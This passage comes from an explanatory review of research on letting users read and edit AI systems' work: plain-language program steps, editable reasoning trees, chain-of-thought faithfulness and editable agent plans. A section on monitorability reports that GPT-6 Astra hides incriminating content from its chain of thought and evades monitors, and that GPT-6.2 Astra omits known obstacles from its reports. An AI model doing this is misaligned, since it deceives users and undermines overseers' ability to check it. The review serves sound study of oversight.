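This is modest evidence for the steps, though the study was a hard test for them. The other version gave good advice, and the tables had only 20 to 30 rows, so participants could check many results by eye. Steps should be more useful with thousands of rows, but the study didn't test that. It is also weak evidence about people who can't program, since 14 of the 24 participants had at least moderate programming experience.

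### Changing the process itself

Users of Liu and colleagues' add-in edit a description of the program, and Codex must then write a program to match. *PromptPaint* (Chung and Adar, 2023) instead lets users change the process itself by switching prompts while an image is being generated. Its model removes noise from the image over many rounds, guided by a list of numbers derived from the prompt, and PromptPaint can replace those numbers between rounds. For example, a user who starts with "banana on the ground" and switches to "a futuristic car" partway through can get a futuristic car in the shape of a banana, because the early rounds set the overall form and the later ones fill in the detail. The user can also stop, return to an earlier round and switch at a different point.

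The new prompt guides all the remaining rounds, so users don't depend on a model to turn an edited description back into a process. Knowing when to switch is difficult. Chung and Adar tested PromptPaint with eight amateurs and novices, and five had trouble with this function, more than had trouble with any of the other three. A half-finished image is mostly noise, so they couldn't tell what it would become. Sometimes even an early switch made little difference to the picture.

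Liu and colleagues' users could read the steps but had to rely on Codex to follow their edits, while PromptPaint's users could intervene in the process but couldn't read it. Chung and Adar suggest a model that works from coarse blocks of colour to fine ones. A user could then see a blonde patch where the hair would be and recolour it before the model drew the hair. This would make the process itself readable without a surrogate, but it would require a different kind of model.

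### Editing assumptions before the code

In Liu and colleagues' system, users see the steps only after the program has run. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, showed users the steps earlier. They had watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT and found that 36 of the 301 prompts corrected an assumption the AI had made. Users often had to work out the assumption from the code before they could correct it.

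Stepwise and Phasewise are two data-analysis systems built on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Stepwise divides an analysis into small goals. For each goal, the model lists its assumptions and what it will do about them, and the user edits the list. The model then writes and runs the code before proposing the next goal. Phasewise covers the whole analysis in three phases, in which the user edits assumptions about every relevant column, then a plan, then the code. A third system, built for comparison, works like ChatGPT. It lists its assumptions, but users can change them only by sending another message.

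Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python did two tasks with each system. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI would fail without help, and it failed in all ten trial runs of each task on each system. One task asked for the most popular Korean dramas with a single genre, and a correct answer had to exclude dramas whose genre was listed as "Unknown". Phasewise displayed the values in each column, where one participant spotted "Unknown" and immediately changed the assumption.

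Participants felt significantly more in control with Stepwise and Phasewise than with the chat system. They also found it easier to intervene when the AI went wrong and to verify its answers. But they were not clearly more successful. Across the three systems, participants completed 101 of the 108 tasks, and the seven failures (one with chat, two with Phasewise and four with Stepwise) were too few to compare. Tasks took an average of about nine minutes with chat, ten with Stepwise and eleven with Phasewise, but the difference was not significant. Phasewise also displayed so much information that participants felt more overwhelmed than with chat.

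The completion figures are high partly because the researcher pointed out what was still wrong when a participant declared a wrong answer finished. This happened 13 times with chat, 10 with Phasewise and 8 with Stepwise. The differences are too small to show a benefit, but a larger study might find one. The counts also show that people who felt in control still accepted wrong answers.

It is hard to tell how much of the participants' sense of control came from the editable assumptions, because Stepwise and Phasewise also let people edit the code, ask questions about it and explore the data in a side panel, none of which they could do in the chat system. Most participants liked being able to edit the code and preferred to make small changes that way.

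*Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) found a similar preference. Participants could edit a program by direct manipulation (acting on what they saw on the screen) or by describing the change in words. They used words for only 181 of 2,946 edits, about 6%, and explained that they often already knew how to make the change directly, so describing it was no faster. The 6% probably understates the value of words, since participants tried them for repetitive or far-reaching changes, and one such edit can replace many small ones. Still, both studies suggest that a plain-language account will matter most to people who can't make the change themselves, and Kazemitabaar and colleagues recruited only people who could.

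### When the code doesn't follow the edit

A surrogate process gives users control only if the new code follows their edits. Liu and colleagues tested the easier case of unedited steps. They sent the steps for each program back to Codex and compared the results of the old and new programs. The results matched about 85% of the time, both for 126 problems from an online programming forum and for 191 requests from the study. So a user who resubmitted the steps unchanged would have got a different answer about one time in seven. A current model would probably do better than Codex, but a designer would need to repeat the test to know.

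Kazemitabaar and colleagues saw the same problem with real edits. The model sometimes appeared to ignore a changed assumption, which they think is more likely when a small change sits in a long and complicated prompt. When a user edited something early in the analysis, their system also regenerated everything after it and discarded any edits the user had made there. One participant unexpectedly lost an edit this way, and others avoided changing early assumptions because they would have to redo their work. Some preferred chat because they knew how a message would affect the answer but not what editing an assumption would do.

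The account can also omit the detail that is wrong. One of Liu and colleagues' participants asked for each astronaut's hours divided by the number of missions. Codex should have counted the commas, added one, and divided the hours by the total. Instead, its program divided the hours by the number of commas and then added one to the result, which for Acaba gives 3,308 hours. The step read "column Space Flight (hr) divided by count "," from column Missions + 1", which fits both calculations. The participant added parentheses to make the order clear and resubmitted. The new program's steps were worded exactly as before, so the participant could not tell from them whether the parentheses had worked.

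Even so, a fixed translation is safer here than a description the model writes freely. If a language model had described Sherry's first program, its input would probably have included her request, and "divides each astronaut's hours by the number of missions" would have been a natural summary. The program was supposed to do that, but it was counting "STS", and a reader would have had no reason to suspect the error. The fixed procedure works only from the program, so it can't describe what the user intended instead of what the program does.

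A fixed translation is also less likely to describe work that never happened. In response to one request, Codex wrote out a column of averages as plain numbers instead of a formula. The first three were right, but the next two were double the correct values. The add-in produced no steps for this program, which contained no calculation to describe. A model asked to explain the numbers could easily have supplied a plausible calculation. (The next section looks at whether models describe their own reasoning accurately.)

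Faults in a fixed procedure are also easier to repair than faults in a model's free-form explanation. If a developer changes the procedure to print parentheses, the ambiguous step becomes clear for every user and every program. The developer can ask the model to be more careful but can't be sure that it will be.

Liu and colleagues' procedure handles common operations on tables, but not loops or programs that define their own functions. In the study, it failed to produce steps for 13 of 159 requests. The user can at least see when steps are missing, whereas a wrong account looks the same as a correct one. But longer programs often use loops and functions, and Liu and colleagues suggest that a language model might write the steps in future.

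The assumptions in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' system are already of this kind. The model writes them before it writes the code, and nothing guarantees that the code matches them. Their participants could check by reading the code, and one remarked that "you still have to read all the code", but someone who can't program can't check this way.

A looser description of a program can be easier to check if its phrases are linked to the code they describe. *NaturalEdit* (2025) gives users an editable plain-language version of a program, with an interactive mapping between the text and the code. Participants completed 95.0% of their tasks correctly with it, more than with the comparison tool, and took about the same time. They also rated their understanding of the code higher, with a median of 6.5 against 4.5. These results are more encouraging than those of the two earlier studies, which found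 better recovery or a greater sense of control but no gain in success. However, the mapping helps only people who can understand some of the code.

Designers also have to decide which parts of the work to show. The system in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) divides an agent's work into steps, each of which should cover either an operation that changes the data or the calculation, or a decision that affects what comes later. This rule is sensible and would include the way Sherry's program counted missions. But the evaluation relied more on how capable participants felt of steering the agent than on how well they steered it, partly because steering has no established measure. Researchers could adapt Liu and colleagues' test into one by making edits whose correct effects are known, regenerating the code, and counting how often the result changes as it should.

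## Reading and correcting a model's written reasoning

Liu and colleagues could translate Codex's work into plain language because that work was a program. When somebody asks an AI where to spend a holiday or whether to confront a friend, there is usually no program, and the closest thing to a visible method is the chain of thought. Developers train some language models, called reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The chain of thought is already in ordinary language, so it looks like a ready-made surrogate process, but most products let users see only part of it, and few let them change it.

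### What the main products show

A product can show the full chain of thought, a summary of it, or short notes on what the system has found and will do next. Few people would read the full text for every request. OpenAI says its models may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) before answering.

OpenAI and Anthropic both withhold the full text of the reasoning from users of the models they run on their own systems. Developers who build apps with OpenAI's models through its API, a connection between programs, can request a summary but not the original. In OpenAI's example, the request is for the capital of France. The summary includes a remark that the question is straightforward, the idea of mentioning the history and art of Paris, and a decision to keep the answer short.

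Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide to the Claude API, describes a similar arrangement in which recent Claude models return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for it, and then the developer gets a summary written by a different model. Anthropic is also testing a setting that returns only progress notes. One sample note reads "Confirmed the retry path never refreshes the expired token" and then names the file the agent is about to edit. Someone following an agent's work may find a note like this more useful than pages of reasoning.

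Open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anybody can download and run, provide the full text of their reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can process that text, and adds that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer it for now. According to AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide for customers who use Claude through Amazon, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary.

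| Model, with reasoning switched on | Reasoning text the app receives by default | What the developer can request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Full text | |
| Claude 4 models up to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Summary | No text, for faster responses |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later models | None | Summary or, with some models, progress notes |
| OpenAI's hosted reasoning models | None | Summary, with most models |
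| gpt-oss and DeepSeek-R1 | Full text | |

The app's developer then decides how much of this reasoning to show users. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) report in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* that chat apps such as ChatGPT and Gemini usually showed short paragraphs of reasoning in 2025.

Anthropic says it summarizes its models' reasoning to prevent misuse. Summarizing also means that users can't correct the reasoning where it goes wrong, because the model that did the reasoning never receives the summary. When the conversation continues, Anthropic's server restores the original reasoning from an encrypted copy, which the developer has to send back unchanged. A user who sees a mistaken assumption in the summary has to correct it in a new message and hope that the model takes it into account. OpenAI at least lets developers pass on a user's instructions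 while the model is still working.

### Turning the reasoning into a tree

Pang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Reasoning*, built Hippo, a system that lets users edit a model's reasoning. They based it on DeepSeek-R1 because they needed the full text of the reasoning. A second model, GPT-4o, organizes that text so that users can navigate it.

In one example, a user asks, "Where should I travel to during the spring break?" DeepSeek-R1 writes a chain of thought, and GPT-4o divides it into topics, such as beach destinations, and subtopics, such as less crowded beaches. Hippo displays these one at a time as boxes in a tree, finishing one topic and its subtopics before starting the next. The user can stop it at any point to edit a box, delete a box and everything below it, regenerate a box, or add a new one.

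GPT-4o also marks places where the user's knowledge would help. At one point, DeepSeek-R1 generates a question about the budget, then plans to include some cheap options. Hippo pauses there so that the user can give a budget or skip the question. An early version paused at every box, which demanded too much attention. Users also got annoyed when different branches raised nearly the same question, so the system now checks for duplicates before asking.

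When the user has finished editing, Hippo replaces DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with the edited text, and the model writes its answer from there. This gives the user more direct control than sending a correction in a message, because the model continues from the edited reasoning as if it had generated the text itself.

Finally, the user can point to a sentence in the answer and see the related boxes highlighted. GPT-4o chooses these boxes by judging which parts of the reasoning support the sentence. The highlighting therefore shows a plausible connection but can't establish that DeepSeek-R1 used those parts when it wrote the sentence.

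Sixteen people tried Hippo and a comparison system that showed the reasoning as ordinary text, which they could also edit. With each system, they considered a dilemma, such as whether to take over the finances of ageing parents who resent help. They then rated a series of statements on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Statement | Editable text | Hippo | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| I could easily control the reasoning steps | 4.19 | 5.75 | Yes |
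| I could make sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | Yes |
| I was aware of the assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | Yes |
| I feel confident about my decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | Yes, narrowly |
| I am satisfied with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 | No |
| I read the response fairly cautiously | 3.56 | 4.31 | No |
| I could see myself using this for important decisions | 4.00 | 5.25 | No |

The participants felt more in control, but the dilemmas had no correct answers, so the study can't show whether they made better decisions. Working on the reasoning made seven participants more cautious about Hippo's response than about the other system's, and seven less cautious. One of the less cautious participants said that after spending time on the reasoning, they trusted the response to reflect their feedback.

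Hippo's questions may have mattered more than the tree. Every participant answered some of them, but people rarely edited a box unless the system had asked them something. With plain text, only four people typed in their own experiences or opinions. One of the others said, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." An ordinary chatbot that asked three good questions before answering might have had much of the same effect, and it would be useful to compare Hippo with one in the next study.

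It is also unclear whether people want to read and correct a model's reasoning regularly. Before the study, 11 of the 16 participants rarely or never looked at a model's reasoning. One participant said that being asked for confirmation so often made the model seem less capable. A neuroscientist who later used Hippo for a question about memory liked adding follow-up questions to the tree, but felt they had the answer about halfway through and wanted to skip to the response.

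### Whether the text describes the real process

Editing the written reasoning helps only if the answer depends on it, and that reasoning may not describe how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the extent that its steps match the mechanisms that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that these mechanisms are hard to interpret directly, so researchers usually look for inconsistencies between what a model writes and how it behaves.

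Researchers can check whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer by planting a hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) used this method and reached the conclusion in its title. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, then answers C when a researcher asks again and adds that the user believes the answer is C. If the model's reasoning argues for C from the facts and never mentions the user's belief, a reader sees a plausible argument but doesn't learn what probably changed the answer. A single case proves little because models can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so researchers need to compare many questions with and without hints.

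People often give hints like this without meaning to. A homeowner might write, "I'm leaning towards the cheaper builder. Which quote is better?" If the model recommends the cheaper builder and gives sensible reasons, the homeowner can't tell from the reasoning whether the model would have recommended the same one to someone leaning the other way. Asking again in a new conversation, without stating a preference, is a better check than reading the reasoning closely.

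Reasoning models seem to produce more faithful written reasoning than models without a separate reasoning step. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier test in which three of them, QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful. But that test used only hints about the user's opinion and questions from a single exam collection, so it is weak evidence about other influences.

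Researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints in the questions. If a model answers yes both to "Is the Tagus longer than the Douro?" and to "Is the Douro longer than the Tagus?", and argues differently each time, its arguments probably didn't determine its answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* used ordinary questions and found that reasoning models were generally more faithful, though still not entirely.

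*Lie to Me* describes earlier work on Claude in which researchers cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes into it, or reworded it to measure its effect on the answer. A model that gives the same answer despite an inserted mistake may have noticed and corrected the mistake, or may not have been relying on that step. In the second case, a user's correction to the step probably wouldn't change the answer either, which makes the test especially relevant to Hippo. Faithfulness also varied with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a tree that gives users control over the answer to one question may give them very little over the answer to another.

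### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

A chain of thought can accurately describe part of a model's reasoning and still leave out what the reader most needs to know. Researchers therefore also study monitorability, roughly how well a reader can detect important things about the model's behaviour from the text. *Lie to Me* reports that monitorability varies sharply between families of models.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. The finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, so it doesn't measure how often Astra misleads people who ask it for ordinary help. OpenAI also thinks the risk may be mostly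 limited to tasks that need less reasoning. Bensinger's *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (2026) likewise reports that Astra can't yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems.

OpenAI found that Astra's behaviour had improved in other ways. It was better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope, and it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. If the system that raised the flags also read the chain of thought, part of that drop could be due to the change in what Astra writes. If the improvement is real, users have fewer problems to find, though they are also less likely to find the remaining ones by reading the chain of thought.

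OpenAI's monitors can examine the full chain of thought along with the model's actions, but a user of the hosted model sees at most a summary. Anything missing from the chain of thought will also be missing from an accurate summary, which may omit other details too.

Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at avoiding monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. It is also more likely to omit known obstacles when it reports on its work. These omissions probably matter more to most users, who read the final report far more often than the reasoning behind it. If an agent comparing insurance quotes can't open one insurer's site, it should say so, because the missing quote could be the cheapest.

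Future models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that can do some reasoning internally instead of as text. The experts it interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. According to TNW (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, dismissed the reporting as "confused" and wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability". If that race happened, a better display would not help users, because there would be little text to display.

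### Why visible work can raise trust too much

Even an accurate account can lead people to trust an answer more than they should. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) ran five experiments that simulated travel and dating websites. People sometimes preferred a site that made them wait while it showed signs of effort to one that responded at once, even though both returned identical results.

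A chain of thought appearing word by word also gives people visible work to watch while they wait, but unlike a travel site's progress display, it contains reasons a user could check. Chen and colleagues tested whether people use those reasons well. They asked 752 people to act as hiring managers and predict which candidates an employer had hired, and paid them 7.5 cents for each correct decision. Participants could learn the employer's preferences from ten past cases. For each candidate, they made a decision alone, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then made a final decision.

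For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI had the same two ratings, one for education and one for experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more to the outcome than either of the others. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, a second saw a brief version of its reasoning, and a third saw a long version.

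| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, user knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing more, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Participants who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI less often once they knew more than it did, as they should have. The groups that saw reasoning also became more sceptical, but to a lesser degree, so their trust was less well calibrated.

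The smaller gain in accuracy among the groups that saw the AI's reasoning doesn't prove that they made worse decisions in the second half than the group that saw no reasoning. When people and the AI had the same information, the AI was better at the task, and Chen and colleagues report that displaying its reasoning made participants modestly more accurate because they followed the AI more. Those groups therefore started from a higher level and had less room to gain. Their agreement with the AI in the second half was about four percentage points higher, which is more direct evidence of overreliance.

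This effect differs somewhat from the labor illusion. All three groups knew that the AI was thinking, and the long version, which showed more work, persuaded people no more than the brief one. Seeing some reasons seems to have been enough. The researchers had also tidied up Gemini's reasoning so that each line of argument ended at the recommendation. A rawer text, with hesitations and dead ends, might have made readers more doubtful. Experienced recruiters judging real applicants might also have more confidence in their own impressions than these participants did.

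### When an incomplete account still helps

A model's written reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete, because the user may recognize a mistake in it. Hippo's budget example illustrates this. If the model writes that it should include cheap hotels and the user is planning a honeymoon, the user can correct this without knowing anything else about how the model works. If the model wasn't relying on that assumption, the user has lost only a few seconds.

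Finding no mistakes in a chain of thought is much weaker evidence than finding one. The homeowner who finds nothing wrong with the argument for the cheaper builder has learned that the argument is reasonable, but not that it led to the recommendation. It therefore makes sense to read a chain of thought for things to correct rather than for reassurance.

The task partly determines how likely the text is to contain the mistake. In July 2025, around forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions published a position paper on monitoring chains of thought. Crouse (2025) reports in *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box* that they distinguished between tasks for which a model needs to reason in writing and tasks for which it merely tends to. They added that it was unclear how far monitoring's successes up to then had depended on the model needing to reason in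 writing.

A model probably has to write out its reasoning to compare three mortgages over 25 years, because it must work out intermediate totals and use them in later steps. If it writes down the wrong interest rate, the borrower can spot the error, and the final figures will very likely depend on it. When choosing the better of two cover letters, however, a model could pick one immediately and then write reasons that suit the choice. This fits OpenAI's suggestion that Astra's evasion is mostly a risk on tasks that need less reasoning. More capable models will probably need to write less for any given task, so they may be able to compare the mortgages without writing out the steps.

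To correct a model's reasoning, the user also has to know something about the subject. People have better information about their own budgets, families and plans than any model has, so displayed reasoning is useful for personal advice even when it is short. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar disease can read every step without being able to tell which is wrong. The neuroscientist who used Hippo knew enough about memory to ask good follow-up questions, but a student using the same tree might have accepted all of it.

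The hiring experiment shows a harder case, in which the AI's reasoning left out something important that the researchers had told users. Users had to notice the omission rather than correct a false statement. Chen and colleagues suggest studying systems in which a user can interrupt and ask whether the AI has considered a particular factor. Hippo already makes this possible by letting users add a box of their own, but its participants seldom changed the reasoning until a question prompted them to.

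## Editing an agent's plan before it runs

An agent's plan is much shorter than its chain of thought, and the agent treats it as instructions. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop, and the agent plans to look on Amazon. If the user knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger, they can change that step before the agent starts. The request was already clear, so the user is correcting only the method. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Magentic-UI*, a paper about a Microsoft research system of the same name. They call this kind of cooperation co-planning, because the user and the AI write and revise the plan together.

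### Lists of steps

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu et al., 2024) puts an agent inside a document editor for researchers. A researcher highlights a question in their notes, and the agent suggests several plans for answering it. The plan they choose appears in the document as a bulleted list, which they can edit like any other list. Each step has a switch that assigns it to the agent or the researcher. Feng and colleagues added the switch after interviewing nine PhD students, who wanted help finding papers but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves. One said of reading and tinkering that "the process is as helpful as the final result".

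Editing one step can make later steps pointless. If a researcher changes a step to list prominent authors instead of papers, a later step that finds similar papers has no papers to work from. Cocoa detects this and replaces the later steps with new ones. Some participants wanted to keep the old steps too, because their results were still useful, but a top-to-bottom document has no good way to hold two versions of a plan.

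Researchers can also run a Cocoa plan one step at a time, correct a step's output, and change the rest of the plan based on what they find. For example, they might remove irrelevant papers from a search before the agent summarizes the others.

Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and a chat version of the same agent on open questions from their own projects. Their Cocoa plans had 86 steps, of which they edited 28, reassigned 15 and added 12. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for chat, but didn't find either system significantly more useful or easier to use. The chat version lacked both editable plans and a way to run single steps, so the study can't show which of these features made Cocoa easier to steer.

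In the lab, most participants gave every step to the agent, partly because they were short of time. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week in their own research and kept more steps for themselves, including close reading and working out the main idea of a project. Their choices that week are probably a better guide to which parts of the method they wanted to control.

Magentic-UI browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its plan is a list in plain language, which the user can edit by hand or by sending a message, then accept by pressing a button. Mozannar and colleagues point out that a plan written as a Python program could be far more flexible, but fewer people could read it. They argue that the user and the agent should plan together because a run can take minutes to hours, and a misunderstanding takes much less work to fix before it starts. After a successful run, the user can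 save the plan and reuse it.

Twelve people used Magentic-UI for an hour. Seven edited plans to add their own preferences. Four said the agent followed its plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it didn't incorporate their changes. Most also tried to change the plan while the agent was working, with mixed success. Three thought having to approve a new plan right after asking for the change was excessive.

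A plan can also be too brief to settle much. When Mozannar and colleagues ran Magentic-UI without users on four collections of test tasks, the median plan had only two steps in three of the four. In one of their examples, the agent plans to make a spreadsheet of the latest papers on a topic by searching for the papers and then writing the file. A user who accepts this plan hasn't agreed to how the agent will decide which papers are relevant. In the user study, one participant saw during a run that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site. The participant said this "kinda defeats the point", but trusted the answer anyway.

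Mozannar and colleagues also tested the system with a language model playing the user. This simulated user had a human-written plan for each task and gave hints from it. On 162 difficult questions, the share of correct answers rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. However, the simulated user could also help during the run, and the system relied on it for the final answer in 18% of the tasks, so the improvement can't be credited to planning alone. (The next section describes an experiment on whether real people's involvement improves results.)

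### Plan modes in coding agents

Several coding products now have a plan mode, in which the agent studies a project and proposes changes but can't yet make them. Google made this mode available by default in Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent, in March 2026 (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026, *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*). In plan mode, the agent can read files and search the web, but the only files it can write are its own plans.

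Gemini CLI's guide *Plan Mode* describes an agent that asks the user questions and discusses an approach, then writes the plan as a text file. Users can open this file in an ordinary editor to rewrite, reorder or delete steps. They can also leave comments, such as asking whether the agent should reuse some existing code. The agent revises the plan and asks for approval. Once the user approves, it leaves plan mode and starts work.

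The restriction on tools is the kind of barrier that Lemkin lacked when he typed his code freeze into a chat. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a similar read-only mode for its agent. Other plan modes depend more on the model following instructions. Ronacher (2025) examined one that was mostly a short preset prompt, and the agent's file-editing tool remained available throughout.

Even an enforced restriction ends when the user approves the plan. Gemini CLI then switches by default from the stronger model that wrote the plan to a faster one that carries it out. If a script runs the agent with nobody present, the software approves the plan automatically and the agent proceeds without asking for confirmation. Since 18 June 2026, Gemini CLI has been available only to business customers, and *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* directs other users to Google's Antigravity products.

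### When the plan is a graph

A list puts steps in order but doesn't show which steps depend on which. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents the plan as a graph. Its prototype, AMBIPOM, uses a language model, called the planner, to divide a task among four agents specialized in search, mathematics, code and everyday reasoning. Each box in the graph shows one subtask, the name of its agent, and its inputs and outputs. An arrow from one box to another means the second subtask needs a result from the first.

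He and colleagues classify a user's edits along three axes:

- **Mode:** the user changes the graph by hand or describes the change in text.
- **Scope:** the change applies to the whole plan or to a part the user has selected.
- **Level:** the change is a single small edit, such as deleting an arrow, or a compound one, such as merging several boxes or splitting one in two.

The first two axes determine how AMBIPOM updates the plan. Let P be the current plan, P′ the new plan, S the selected part, and Δ the user's edit or message. Then:

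- edit by hand: P′ = apply(P, Δ)
- text about the whole plan: P′ = planner(P, Δ)
- text about a selected part: P′ = planner(S, Δ) ⊕ (P without S)

The symbol ⊕ means fitting the rewritten part back into the rest of the plan. A hand edit involves no language model, so the plan changes exactly as the user specified. When the user sends a message about the whole plan, the planner rewrites all of it and could change any part. When the message is about a selected part, the planner rewrites that part and the software keeps the rest unchanged.

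When a user selects part of a plan, the planner receives only the boxes in that part and a description of their inputs and outputs. He and colleagues withheld the rest of the plan because irrelevant detail can lead the model to break the required format. Compound edits can combine the two modes. For instance, a user can ask the planner to work out how to split a box, and the software then makes the split.

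### A correction that makes the answer worse

One of the tasks in the Magentic-UI study shows how these edits differ. A family has two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old, and wants to know how much it would save with annual passes to an aquarium if it went four times a year. Suppose that a day ticket costs $40 for an adult and $30 for a child, a pass costs $100 for an adult and $70 for a child, and the two-year-old gets in free. (These prices and the plan below are invented.)

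| Step | Needs | First plan | After a text correction to step 3 | After a hand edit to step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find day-ticket prices | | $40 and $30 | $40 and $30 | $40 and $30 |
| 2. Find pass prices | | $100 and $70 | $100 and $70 | $100 and $70 |
| 3. Work out the cost of four visits with day tickets | Step 1 | $560 | $440 | $440 |
| 4. Work out the cost of passes | Step 2 | $340 | $340 | $270 |
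| 5. Subtract to find the saving | Steps 3 and 4 | $220 | $100 | $170 |

The user notices that step 3 charges for both children, selects it, and writes, "The two-year-old gets in free." The planner changes the number of children in that step from two to one, and the cost of the visits falls to the correct $440.

The final answer is now further from the true saving of $170. The first plan's answer of $220 was $50 too high, and the corrected plan's answer of $100 is $70 too low. Step 4 also counted two paying children, and the two mistakes had partly cancelled out. The planner could not have fixed step 4 because it received only step 3.

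The user can fix this by opening step 4 and changing the number of children by hand. A message about the whole plan might have corrected both steps at once, but the planner could then also have reworded the other three.

A local correction can also fail because it needs information from elsewhere in the plan. Suppose the user selects step 5 and asks for the saving per visit. Step 5 receives two totals, but the number of visits appears only in step 3. The planner has to guess the number or write a step that needs an input no other step passes to it.

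### What thirteen users did

He and colleagues compared AMBIPOM with a simpler version of itself. The simpler version let users send messages about the whole plan or make small edits by hand. The full version also let them send messages about a selected part and merge or split boxes. Thirteen volunteers from a single industry research lab, all of whom used language models at least daily, answered four questions with each version, including one about the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books. They started each question with a plan that could contain errors, and had to correct it and produce the answer.

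The advanced tools did not lead to better plans. Participants got 37 of 52 answers right (about 71%) with the simpler version and 33 (63%) with the full one. They took just over eight minutes per question with either. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance, and He and colleagues didn't test it for significance. Participants did find changing the graph easier with the full version, rating the mental effort at 3.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.4.

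He and colleagues also scored the plans from 0 to 3 according to how many essential steps they contained. The plans averaged 2.9 with the simpler version and 2.8 with the full one, so nearly all of them had the right steps, yet about a third of the answers were wrong. A plan can include every necessary step and still contain a bad formula, which a user would catch by reading the plan. An agent can also look up the wrong fact while following a good plan, and reading the plan would not reveal that error.

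Ten of the 13 participants went through the plan and tidied it before they ran anything. The other three ran it early to see what would fail. Correcting plans was the task they had been set, so people using an ordinary product may review less carefully. (A later section covers how often people reject plans in Claude Code.)

Of the 178 messages that participants wrote to the planner, 169 were instructions, such as to split a box or use another box's output. Only nine described a problem and left the planner to fix it. Participants had usually decided on the change before they wrote, so the messages saved them some editing but little thinking. Their expertise may partly explain this. Someone who can tell that a total looks wrong but not why would have to describe the problem, and the study has very few examples of how well that works.

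Participants tended to mix the tools, for instance by sending a message to restructure the plan and then fixing details by hand. They rated hand edits as closer to what they intended, and messages as easier. No participant named manual editing as their favourite method, but participants used it when they wanted precise control. One compared sending a message about the whole plan to "rolling a dice" and avoided doing so in case it ruined the plan.

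People also checked less as the session went on. At first they recalculated figures and inspected intermediate results, but later they were more likely to accept an answer that looked plausible. He and colleagues observed this decline but didn't measure it. They attribute it to fatigue, which is believable because the sessions lasted between 70 minutes and almost three hours. Richer editing tools might make the problem worse by taking attention away from checking. Participants performed an average of 45 editing operations with the full version and 30 with the simpler one.

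### Rewriting the whole plan or only a part

He and colleagues then tested how well a language model revises plans when the user's request is clear. They took 200 correct plans and damaged them in known ways, for example by removing a step or assigning it to the wrong agent. This produced 1,150 broken plans, each with a message explaining how to repair it. They could compare every repaired plan with the original.

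For the 250 broken plans from mathematics problems, they also ran the repaired plan and checked the answer. Rewriting the whole plan gave 84.0% correct answers, while rewriting only the selected part gave 54.5%. The table breaks these results down by the repair the plan needed. The third column of figures is for a planner that could read the whole plan but rewrote only the selected part.

| Repair needed | Whole plan rewritten | Selected part rewritten | Selected part rewritten, whole plan visible |
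|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing step | 86.0% | 12.8% | 37.8% |
| Change a step's description | 86.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| Change a step's agent | 86.0% | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| Merge two consecutive steps | 86.0% | 85.7% | 90.0% |
| Merge two parallel steps | 76.0% | 2.0% | 40.0% |
| All repairs | 84.0% | 54.5% | 65.7% |

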